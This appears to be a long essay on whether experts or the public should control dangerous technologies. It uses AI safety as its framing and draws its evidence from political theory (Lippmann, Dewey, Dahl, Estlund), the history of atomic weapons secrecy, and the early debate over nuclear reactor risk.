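# Expert contempt for public opinion in AI safety debates, and the evidence on who judges risk better

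## What the argument from public ignorance says

The argument from public ignorance is that the public does not understand some technology, so a small qualified group should control it. Since 1945, people close to atomic weapons, nuclear power and artificial intelligence have made versions of it. Political theorists have other names for the general pattern. Robert Dahl called it guardianship, meaning rule by a minority with supposedly special qualifications, and argued against it with nuclear weapons as the hard case. More recent writers use the term epistocracy, meaning rule by those who know.

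AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially systems so capable that people might lose control of them. The question of who decides arises there because a few companies build the most capable models, while the outcome that many in the field fear most, human extinction or something close to it, would affect everyone, including people who never used the technology. It also arises because the people who worried about this early on were a small group with technical training. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a technical community that raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

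### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

- **Ignorance premise:** most people know little about the technology or misjudge its risks.
- **Comparison premise:** the experts in question judge those risks better than lay people do, lay people being those without professional training in the risk at hand.
- **Harm premise:** involving the public would make outcomes worse, through panic, bad law, polarisation or a race between rivals.
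- **Trust premise:** the people who get control would use it for everyone's benefit.
- **Conclusion:** a small qualified group should control the technology.

Suppose a factory beside a town wants to double the chlorine it keeps on site. Its five safety engineers say they alone should decide, because the townspeople know nothing about chlorine. Their argument fails if any one of its premises is false, even if the rest are true. Half the townspeople may have worked at the plant and know about chlorine. The engineers may be guessing too, because they have never dealt with a tank this size. A town vote might lead only to a second shut-off valve and a short delay. Or the engineers may collect a bonus for every tonne in storage. They may still have some other argument for deciding alone.

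The ignorance premise is the easiest of the four to support with a survey, but such surveys prove less than they seem to. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund points out that parents do rather badly when pollsters ask them about important matters in raising healthy, educated children, but this hardly means they cannot make good decisions for their children. He thinks the same caution should apply to voters who fail quizzes about politics.

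Estlund also denies that being right would give experts authority over others. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best what a patient needs, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to the political authority over them. Estlund grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he requires a justification for power that every reasonable point of view could accept. Under this test, a sensible citizen's doubt about who the experts are carries weight, while a racial supremacist's objections do not.

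*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out how democrats can respond to the anti-democratic argument. That argument holds only if political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and knowing them confers a right to rule. Some democrats reply that there are no true answers, only preferences. Others reply that knowledge of the answers is spread evenly. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the claim that knowledge confers a right to rule.

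*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the political philosopher Jason Brennan's answer to this. Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, but he rests his own case on what he calls an anti-authority tenet, which holds that incompetent people should not have power over others. This is a serious reply, because a vote on the chlorine tank binds the neighbours as well as the voter. It makes the argument depend more on the ignorance and harm premises. But somebody still has to hold the power taken from the many, so a defender of narrow control who follows Brennan needs the trust premise as much as before.

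### Ignorance, contempt and exclusion

Critics of the argument often hear contempt in it, and sometimes they are right. But saying that people know little, holding them in contempt and excluding them from a decision are separate things. A physician can find patients ignorant of pharmacology, respect them entirely and let them choose their treatment. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes a writer who would have preferred not to bother with public opinion and had hoped to leave the matter to "the relative experts", meaning the machine learning and safety communities. That preference for narrow control involves no scorn, and the piece also urges the safety community to prepare to engage the public well.

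The best-known quarrel on the subject before 1945 began with Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who served as an intelligence officer in the First World War. According to The Bulwark, he saw in France how closely news reporting and the war effort worked together. His book *Public Opinion* (1922) opens with an island where English, French and German residents lived as friends for six weeks in 1914 because the mail steamer had not yet brought word that their countries were at war. Lippmann argued that everyone, including the powerful, acts on a picture of the world, a "pseudo-environment", and that the picture is often wrong. In 1919, for example, a newspaper falsely reported that American marines had gone into action in the Adriatic on British orders. Senators took up a resolution to find out whether the report was true, and before the debate ended both parties were arguing as if it were.

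From this Lippmann concluded that common interests "very largely elude public opinion entirely" and that only a "specialized class" could manage them. He immediately called that class irresponsible, because it acts on information the public does not have and answers for its acts only afterwards. He did not want experts to govern either. He proposed an intelligence bureau for each federal department, with secure funds, life tenure for its staff and the right to examine any paper, but no part in the decisions. He warned that experts would be tempted to take over the decisions, and that the only institutional safeguard was to keep the staff who investigate separate from the staff who execute.

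In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) was gloomier about the public than before but, if anything, more sympathetic to the individual citizen. About 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted in Chicago's 1923 mayoral election. Lippmann did not blame the rest, because he thought democratic theory had given them an impossible task. He could not manage it himself, though public business was his main interest. He argued that education would not help because the problems change faster than teachers can keep up. Insiders should therefore settle the substance of public questions, because their position lets them understand and act, not because they are better people. The public should support or oppose them, judging only whether they follow a settled rule or their own whims. Lippmann thought the public "can produce only muddle if it meddles" where it has no such test to apply, so it should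 stay out of those questions.

That last phrase is the harm premise, and there is some contempt in the prose around it. Lippmann wanted people to live free of "the trampling and the roar of a bewildered herd". But his argument depends on people's position, not on the public being a herd, so it also applies to experts outside their own work. He remarked that excellent scientists often talk nonsense about politics. Anyone who uses Lippmann to argue for putting scientists in charge of policy has to answer this objection.

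Lippmann's view of education also separates him from what researchers in science communication later named the deficit model, the view that public opposition to a technology comes from lack of knowledge and would fade with education. Believers in the deficit model and readers of Lippmann can agree that people know little, but the first group responds by printing leaflets and the second by keeping the public away from the substance of the issue. Researchers have largely given up the deficit model, because attitudes to technology also depend on feelings and social ties. Someone who opposes a reactor because its operator has lied before will not change sides after a physics lecture. The model also depends on the assumption that anyone who understood the technology would agree with its promoters.

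The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in lectures in 1926 and then in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey acknowledged a debt to Lippmann and accepted much of what he said about the public's present ignorance, but rejected the conclusion that the public should be excluded. If the masses were as foolish and unstable as the case for expert rule claimed, they would hardly submit quietly to being ruled by intellectuals. A class of experts cut off from everyone else would also lose touch with the needs it was supposed to serve. Dewey wrote that the wearer knows that a shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He thought experts should find out the facts and publish them, and the public should judge what those facts mean for its common concerns. He added that nobody could tell how well ordinary people would judge until open inquiry had replaced secrecy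 and propaganda, which is a problem for officials who keep a technology secret and then cite the public's ignorance of it.

Dewey's comparison to a shoe that pinches works well for bad housing or low wages. It works less well for dangers whose worst accident has never happened, because nobody has yet experienced the harm. His argument still supports asking people what they are willing to risk from such dangers, but it gives little reason to think they can tell how large the risk is.

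The harshest of the three was the economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing in 1942 in "The Classical Doctrine of Democracy", a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. He argued that the typical citizen "becomes a primitive again" on entering politics and puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. He attributed this to a weak sense of responsibility rather than low intelligence. In bridge, the task is definite, and players can see their mistakes at once and know they are their own. National politics lacks these conditions, so citizens lose their sense of responsibility. Even a lawyer who is skilled at analyzing a brief doesn't apply that skill when reading the newspaper. Schumpeter found the resulting ignorance, if anything, more shocking in educated people than in uneducated ones.

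If good judgement comes from clear feedback, the comparison premise needs checking case by case. An engineer who has watched a thousand valves fail has had that feedback, but a forecaster of unprecedented catastrophes has not, whatever their degree. Schumpeter himself noted that until the end of the eighteenth century doctors did next to nothing to isolate people with measles or smallpox, though the evidence of contagion now looks plain.

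Schumpeter also gave one of the better examples in favor of concentrated power, Napoleon's religious settlement of 1801 and 1802, which brought a peace that most of France wanted. He thought no democratic process could have reached it, because neither the anticlerical party nor the Catholic one could have made the concessions, though both could live with them once they were imposed. In a footnote he added that Napoleon tried to give people what he thought they wanted or needed whenever his dynastic interests and foreign policy were not concerned, so the trust premise held only where the ruler's own interests were not involved.

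### Questions of fact and questions of value

Suppose the chlorine engineers put the chance of a serious leak at one in ten thousand a year, and suppose they are right. Someone would still have to decide whether the town should bear that risk so that the factory can save on deliveries, whether the households nearest the fence deserve payment, and who may accept the bargain on their behalf. These are questions of value, and training in chemistry gives no special standing to answer them. Expertise settles at most the factual question of how likely an accident is, and only where the experts have good evidence.

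Schumpeter and Estlund reach this limit for different reasons. Schumpeter held that ultimate values lie "beyond the range of mere logic", so no expert could demonstrate them. He added that people who agree on a goal will still disagree about particular measures. Everyone may want health, for example, and they will still quarrel over vaccination. Estlund believes that moral questions have true answers, but he doubts who has them. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), he argued that educated people as a group may share some bias that nobody has yet learned to look for. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research. Estlund replied that those are only the distortions people now know about, and that a reasonable citizen could suspect others.

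Facts and values are not always easy to separate. One death a year for a thousand years and a thousand deaths on a single day come to the same yearly average, and an expert who reports only the average has decided that the difference does not matter. Lay people often think it does, which is one reason they rank risks differently from experts in experiments. But some disputes that sound like disagreements about values rest on factual mistakes. The engineers are entitled to correct a resident who opposes the tank in the mistaken belief that chlorine explodes like petrol.

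### Reasons for narrow control that do not rest on ignorance

Some arguments for keeping control in few hands would hold even if every citizen were an expert. One is the need for secrecy, because a hostile government can read whatever is open to all citizens. Lippmann accepted this argument. He wrote that no statesman endangers an army out of devotion to truth, and he saw nothing misleading in a frank refusal to tell. He objected to leaders who pretend to have told everything. Another argument is speed, because a parliament cannot make a decision within minutes, however well informed its members are.

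The third concerns the single careless actor. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single laboratory. The danger grows with the number of laboratories that can act alone, even if nobody in them is stupid or ill-informed.

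These are good reasons, but none of them fully supports the conclusion of the argument from public ignorance. The need for secrecy can justify hiding a weapon's design without justifying a secret decision to build it. The need for speed supports giving one person authority in an emergency, under rules that a legislature had time to debate beforehand. The arithmetic of the careless actor is a reason to limit how many people can act, not how many have a say. Giving more people a veto makes accidents caused by one careless actor less likely. If only two of the laboratories could release the organism, and both had to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to a quarter of one per cent, though they would sometimes block a safe release.

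## Secrecy and expert control over atomic weapons

The United States built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme that Congress funded although most of its members did not know what it was. After the war, a small number of officials and scientists kept making the main decisions about nuclear weapons. They usually defended this by saying that an enemy might learn something, so they withheld information from voters as well. They seldom defended it by calling the public ignorant.

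### The Franck Report and the Atomic Energy Act

In June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report for the War Department. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) described the seven as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They disclaimed any authority on national policy but wrote that their knowledge obliged them to speak up. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They wrote that America might use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and public opinion at home approved.

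The Franck Report took a mixed view of the public. Polls had found that Americans would disapprove of using poison gas against Japan even if it shortened the war. Franck and his colleagues attributed this partly to "some irrational element in mass psychology", because they thought gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. They still treated the aversion as a reason for restraint, and they expected people to feel the same about atomic bombs once they learned what the bombs did. The report favoured secrecy for strategic reasons. If international control looked hopeless, the committee thought America should put off even a demonstration, to delay the arms race.

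Early polls went against the prediction about public opinion. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing. In a Fortune poll that autumn, nearly a quarter wished the country had quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. Most of these people knew very little about radiation or about conditions in the two cities, so the polls do not show what an informed public would have thought. But they give people who want the public told more a reason to doubt that it will then agree with them.

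The Franck Report had little effect on the decision. According to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, found it unpersuasive. Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* how Army censors later inked out a sentence and reworded a warning that the decision should not rest with "military tacticians alone".

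Some people inside the project wanted to tell the public a good deal about it. Within a week of Hiroshima, the government released a long account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth later recalled that the project's leaders thought a report might be needed to justify the expense, but that making clear how much the bomb had changed world politics mattered far more. Even the officials in charge of secrecy wanted a report, because it gave everyone who had worked on the bomb a published limit to what they could discuss.

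The law review article *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* quotes President Truman's announcement of the Hiroshima bombing, in which he promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power within the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five civilians. It also established a category called restricted data, which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless the Commission had released it. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

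People came to call this kind of information "born secret", because it was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, without an official having to classify it. The rule applied even to ideas drawn from unclassified sources. The political scientist Sterre van Buuren points out in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) that this made it impossible to know what the label covered. The Act's stated ground was the common defence and security, which does not depend on whether citizens have good judgement. The same section directed the Commission to encourage the exchange of scientific information where it could.

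### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue over whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and could release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb alone. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to build the Super.

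The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse an all-out effort to build it. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Their objections were mostly moral and political. The bomb's power had no upper limit, since its makers could always add more deuterium, and the majority feared it might become "a weapon of genocide".

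The committee also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. In it, the government would name deuterium as the main source of energy, describe the scale of the destruction and admit that the weapon had no known peaceful use. It would leave out how the bomb was ignited and what part tritium, another form of hydrogen, played in it. The scientists who knew the secrets best had found a workable way to tell citizens enough to form an opinion without telling engineers how to build a bomb.

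The Commission split three to two against going ahead. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to Truman from its chairman, David Lilienthal, reports that all five commissioners considered public discussion inescapable, necessary and desirable. They thought general discussion would give away no secrets, because the principles were already well known. They worried about a debate fed by leaks and "inflammatory utterances", a mild form of the harm premise, but their remedy was for the President to publish the essential facts.

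The individual statements attached to the memorandum show how differently Lilienthal, Dean and Smyth viewed the public's part in the decision. Lilienthal believed that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems, and that building the Super would strengthen this illusion. Gordon Dean, who favoured keeping the option open, feared that renouncing it publicly would have a bad effect on the American people, and proposed first approaching Moscow in secret. Smyth, by then a commissioner, wrote that the decision "cannot and should not be secret". He said that eight years of thinking about such questions had made him keenly aware of his lack of special competence in them.

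Truman decided the other way, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) cited his responsibility as Commander in Chief to see that the country could defend itself. The announcement contained none of the facts about the weapon's effects that his advisers had wanted published. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman also asked that no further official information come out. So the government officially told Americans that it would pursue the weapon, but not that its own scientific committee had opposed this, or why.

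The committee's report stayed classified for about a quarter of a century. When it came out, Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) judged that the committee's opposition to the bomb had been "basically correct". Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, disagreed, writing in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. The dispute depended on how the Soviet government would respond, and a career in physics gave nobody much help in predicting that. A public debate might have gotten it wrong too, but the premise that the experts in question judge better than the public is weak here, even for a committee that included several of the best physicists alive.

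### Oppenheimer's plea for candour and the fear of panic

By 1953 Oppenheimer had concluded that secrecy was damaging the government's own thinking. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), he complained that he had to describe the arms race "without revealing anything". He compared the two great powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He argued that Americans should know roughly how many bombs their country had, what the bombs could do, how fast this was changing and where the enemy stood.

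Oppenheimer's main argument was that secrecy kept the public ignorant and so prevented public opinion from forming. "Today public opinion cannot exist in this field," he wrote, because no responsible person offers an opinion when he believes that somebody else knows the truth and he does not. Secrecy did not produce a well-informed elite either. A former president who had been briefed on the Soviet programme had publicly doubted the evidence for it, as had two former leaders of the Manhattan Project who no longer had access to the facts. A senior air defence officer had said that it was policy to protect the striking force but not really to protect the country. Oppenheimer thought such follies occurred because the men who knew the facts had nobody to discuss them with.

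Oppenheimer then took up the objections to disclosure. He thought the enemy already had the information, since anyone who analyzed what had been published could work out most of it. He also mentioned a worry that knowing the facts would lead people to despair or to accept preventive war too readily. This is the clearest case in these documents of officials keeping quiet because they feared how the public would react. Oppenheimer replied that a country like the United States could not really survive "if we are afraid of our people". He still wanted some secrets kept, permanently if necessary.

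Other officials were more afraid of mass panic. In August 1953 Val Peterson, head of the federal civil defence agency, published a magazine article, "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?", which warned that it could do more damage than the bomb. The military was already paying for research on panic. From 1950, teams from the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago interviewed survivors at the scenes of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes, partly to learn how people might behave under atomic attack.

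They found very little panic. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist on the project, defined panic in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) as flight in which people lose self-control and stop thinking about anyone else. He found that it occurred only in unusual conditions, when people believed they might be trapped, felt powerless and felt alone. Far more often, survivors looked for their families, dug out their neighbours and improvised. Decades of later disaster research have mostly supported these findings.

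The finding may not hold for nuclear war. A town hit by a tornado can expect help from nearby towns, but a nuclear war might destroy those too. The finding also doesn't address Oppenheimer's version of the worry, since a person can favour preventive war calmly. But officials who withhold a warning because they expect people to stampede are assuming a reaction that researchers have looked for and rarely found.

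In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, and that their panic matters more than the public's because they command resources. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police to leave search and rescue and deal with looters because of reports of violence that turned out to be badly exaggerated. "Elite panic" is a useful idea, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of cases, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

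### Dahl on guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl worked on the problem of democratic control over atomic weapons for more than thirty years. In a 1953 essay for a collection on atomic energy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he argued that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions affecting more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler's had. But he did not think openness would solve this. He wrote that "secrecy or no," atomic energy seemed to present choices that defied wide popular understanding and control, and that traditional theories of democracy had no rational answer.

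Dahl tried to answer this in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). A shortened version that he gave as a lecture in Chile that year, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), starts from the best case for guardianship. Plato and Confucius both held some form of the idea. Corrupt and brutal regimes have used it as an excuse, but Dahl does not count that against it, because democratic ideas would fail the same test. Guardians need to know what the public good is, have the technical knowledge to reach it, and have the virtue to pursue it, but they don't have to be perfect. The case for guardianship is strongest in nuclear weapons policy, since few subjects are as complex and none has such large consequences. If today's experts fall short, a defender of guardianship can propose to train better ones.

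Dahl's first reply concerns moral competence. He lists five questions that any nuclear policy has to answer:

- whether nuclear war can ever be justified
- whether a country may threaten it in order to prevent it
- when, if ever, a country may use the weapons
- which targets it may hit
- when it would be better to surrender than to go on

All of these are at least partly questions of value, even the choice of targets. In a German war game in 1962, the players chose only military targets, but the simulated death toll was still 10 to 15 million. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small circle who made nuclear policy had better moral judgement than other people, and he suspected that their specialization might even weaken it.

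He was less dismissive of the experts' technical knowledge, but he thought they had less of it than their reputation implied. Strategic calculations work well when someone has specified the probabilities and the payoffs, but in nuclear war almost nobody can specify either, so expert judgement rests largely on impressions and intuitions. He cited Paul Bracken, a scholar of military command systems, who knew of no analysis of how a nuclear war in Europe might end. A social scientist at the RAND Corporation, the research institute that did much of the American work on nuclear strategy, had found that the ending of wars was a taboo subject there.

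Dahl's arguments about virtue and consent apply to guardians of any kind. Shaveko's *The democracy and substantive justice* summarizes them as two claims, that even an elite that knows the moral truth will not act on it unless the people control it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. The second claim resembles David Estlund's objection that being right does not give anyone authority over others. Guardians who choose themselves have no authority over anyone who rejects their claim, while guardians whom the people choose and can dismiss are representatives in a democracy. Dahl accepted delegating decisions to experts but objected to giving them control that citizens could not take back, which he thought Americans had done with nuclear weapons.

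Shaveko rejects all three arguments. He argues that governing takes virtues and abilities that some people have more of than others, and that this puts the moral case for universal suffrage in doubt. The premise is hard to deny, but there may be no reliable way to tell who the wise people are, and a wise person whom nobody can remove may not stay trustworthy. Dahl shows that guardians have no special moral competence, but he leaves open whether the public has enough. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he proposed that about a thousand citizens, chosen at random, should study a single issue for perhaps a year and announce their choices, which suggests that he did not think ordinary public opinion was good enough either.

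### Limits that come from the weapons and limits that come from strategy

Dahl asked whether guardians deserve control of nuclear weapons, while van Buuren asks whether anyone else could control them. Van Buuren grants for the sake of argument that deterrence works, and separates the limits that nuclear weapons impose on democracy from those that states have chosen. Citizens can control a policy by electing representatives, by organizing in groups such as parties and unions, or by taking part directly, and all of these require information.

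All nuclear-armed states for which information exists give the decision to launch to the executive, usually to one person. Critics call this the nuclear monarchy. The usual defence is that the decision must be fast, because missiles may arrive within minutes of detection and could kill everyone with authority to respond. Van Buuren points out that this argument applies only to retaliation. By a 1985 American estimate, the president would have had two or three days after a Soviet attack on Europe to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, enough time to consult some legislators. Even retaliation need not be fast if the weapons can survive an attack, as those on submarines can. India plans to retaliate after a delay, which leaves time to reassemble a government.

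Military officers could retaliate weeks after an attack without a president. But in a democracy an elected civilian is supposed to give the order, and that civilian may be dead in ten minutes. The wish for a democratic decision is therefore itself a reason to let one person decide quickly and alone.

Deterrence causes a separate problem if most voters want to threaten nuclear retaliation but never carry it out. They cannot say so without undermining the threat, and a candidate who agrees with them has to sound exactly like one who would launch. Some strategists reply that the mere existence of the weapons deters, in which case nobody needs to bluff. Van Buuren thinks states could adopt that view and could also publish far more about costs and accidents. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, far too long for voters to punish anyone, and officials have used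 secrecy to hide accidents and understate costs, which does nothing to protect bomb designs.

Other limits on democratic control would remain under any nuclear strategy. A nuclear war can destroy the courts and elections that would hold whoever started it to account, and the public cannot stop it by refusing to fight, because so few people need to take part. Nuclear weapons also threaten people everywhere, while only the citizens of nine states have even a nominal say over them. Van Buuren concludes from this that nuclear weapons and democracy are incompatible, although states could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is. The argument about people everywhere is weaker than the one about accountability, because it also applies to carbon emissions, which harm foreigners who have no vote. The accountability argument is stronger because voters can usually learn from a government's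 mistake and remove the government, but they might not survive a nuclear war.

### How the public says it would use the bomb

The best evidence for the guardians is *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. They gave a sample of Americans a news story modelled on the choice the United States faced in 1945. In the story, Iran attacks an American ship and kills 2,403 people, the toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The President can fight on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

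About 56 per cent of respondents who read that the nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians preferred it to the ground war, as did about 48 per cent of those who read that it would kill two million. In both groups, nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the President ordered it. Another group read about a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about two-thirds of them preferred it to the ground war. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion would probably not hold back a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in such a war.

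This result is a problem for anyone who expects the public to restrain the use of nuclear weapons, as Franck's committee did. It is also a bigger problem for Dahl than public ignorance about warheads would be. The respondents were told the death toll, so their answers reflect their values more than their knowledge. The experiment supports the harm premise, because it suggests that giving such a public more influence could make a nuclear strike more likely.

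It is harder to tell whether elites would do better, since few of them answer surveys. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined records of war games that American officials and strategists played between 1958 and 1972, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf later presented strike scenarios to British members of Parliament and citizens, and found the politicians less willing to support nuclear use. Both results favour the elites, though players in a game and politicians in a survey may be more cautious than a frightened cabinet.

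The Iran experiment has limits as evidence. People answered alone, within minutes, about a hypothetical war, after reading that the bomb would probably work. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, in *Still Taboo?* (2021), found that support for nuclear use fell when respondents read vivid descriptions of its effects on people, which is some later evidence for the Franck committee's guess about an informed public.

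The guardians' actual record also matters. A small group decided in secret to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Oppenheimer, American planners had by 1953 a "rather rigid commitment" to opening a war with a massive and unremitting nuclear assault. That plan would probably have killed far more people than the strike on Mashhad, and the public had no part in making it.

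## Nuclear power and the public's fear of it

A power company that wanted to build a reactor had to find a site near its customers and apply for a licence, whereas governments could build bombs in secret. People could read about the company's plan, object at a hearing and vote for a moratorium. From the late 1960s many Americans objected, and some nuclear engineers concluded that the public was bad at judging risk. The dispute helps test the argument that the public is too ignorant to judge risk, because the engineers published estimates of the risk that can be compared with the reactors' record over the following decades.

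### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

The physicist Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and held a patent on the first light-water reactor, the water-cooled type that American power companies mostly bought. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy" (Science, 1972), he wrote that nuclear people had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered energy that would never run out and hardly polluted, and in return society had to provide "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" to which people were unaccustomed (quoted in Nuclear Green, 2010).

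Nuclear power requires vigilance for a very long time because plutonium-239, which reactors produce, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Somebody has to run the reactors carefully, guard the plutonium and stop people from drilling into buried waste, long after today's governments have gone. Weinberg remarked that nuclear weapons already had a "military priesthood" to prevent their accidental use, and he expected civilian nuclear power to need similar vigilance for even longer. Critics adapted the phrase, and "nuclear priesthood" became a common name for a permanent body of experts that nobody else could check.

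In a 1984 report for the American nuclear waste programme, the linguist Thomas Sebeok seriously proposed an "atomic priesthood" that would choose its own members and use rituals and legends to keep everyone else away from the waste for ten thousand years. Most people would avoid the site out of superstition, and only the priesthood would know the real reason. The priesthood would have had to keep the public ignorant, whereas the guardians Robert Dahl described claimed to make up for public ignorance.

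Weinberg didn't want to shut the public out. In another 1972 article, "Science and Trans-Science", he described questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer, such as the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. To measure it directly, someone would have to build a thousand reactors and run them for ten thousand years. As The Scientist reports, he complained of an "escalation of contingency", in which every unlikely accident sounds more plausible once people discuss it in public, so engineers add one safety system after another. But he also praised the openness of the American debate, and he thought it had helped make American reactors safer than Soviet ones.

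Nuclear Green objects that the molten-salt reactors developed at Weinberg's laboratory could have made the bargain obsolete. The reactors might have shortened it, because they can leave less long-lived waste, but any fission reactor leaves caesium and strontium that somebody has to guard for a few centuries, longer than most states have lasted.

Later in the 1970s, American voters defeated several moratorium proposals by about two to one. Some supporters of nuclear power took this for a mandate, but Weinberg concluded in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* that a main source of energy would not survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it.

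### Starr's method and the charge of phobia

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had run a reactor company before becoming a dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought he could find out what risks people accept without asking them. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in Science in 1969, he assumed that society had already found a tolerable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so the balance would show in accident statistics. For activities such as driving, flying and skiing, he compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he measured by how much people spent on the activity or the income they gained from it.

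Starr drew three main conclusions. People accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as a nearby power station. The death rate from disease is a rough upper limit on the risk they will accept. The acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people will accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also estimated that conventional power caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt station, and proposed using such figures as a standard for nuclear plants.

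Starr's method treats the public with some respect, since it takes their behaviour as evidence of what they value. But it works only if people know the risks and have a real choice. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other, and nobody in 1969 chose to breathe coal smoke after reading an estimate of how many people it killed. So anyone who thinks the public is ignorant about risk can't also use Starr's figures to show what risks the public has accepted. The method also assumes that people ought to accept the levels of risk they have put up with in the past.

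Other supporters of nuclear power thought the problem was psychological. In 1980 the psychiatrist Robert DuPont, a specialist in phobias, watched hours of television news about nuclear power for the Media Institute in Washington and concluded that the coverage encouraged "nuclear phobia". He thought reporters, like his phobic patients, dwelt on what might happen instead of what had happened.

DuPont was right that people can fear something more than the evidence justifies, but "phobia" was a poor diagnosis. The psychiatric manual of that year required the patient to recognise the fear as excessive, and most opponents of nuclear power thought their fear was reasonable. The diagnosis also made it easy to ignore what they said, even if they asked the same questions a safety engineer would, such as what would happen if both cooling pumps failed.

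### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the 1970s, American officials could say how bad a reactor accident might be but not how likely it was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, a 1957 government study found that the worst case might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission called the probability "exceedingly low" but admitted that nobody would ever know exactly how low.

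In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission set out to calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of some $4 million. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. By then American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of a melt from the probabilities of smaller failures.

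Engineers used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backward to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail, so they could estimate the chance that a whole system would fail, even if that system had never failed.

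Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start once in a hundred attempts, and either pump can cool the core alone. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose a fire burns through the cables to both pumps once in every thousand attempts. The chance of losing both is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times as high, although neither pump has become less reliable. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it is the hardest part of the method to get right.

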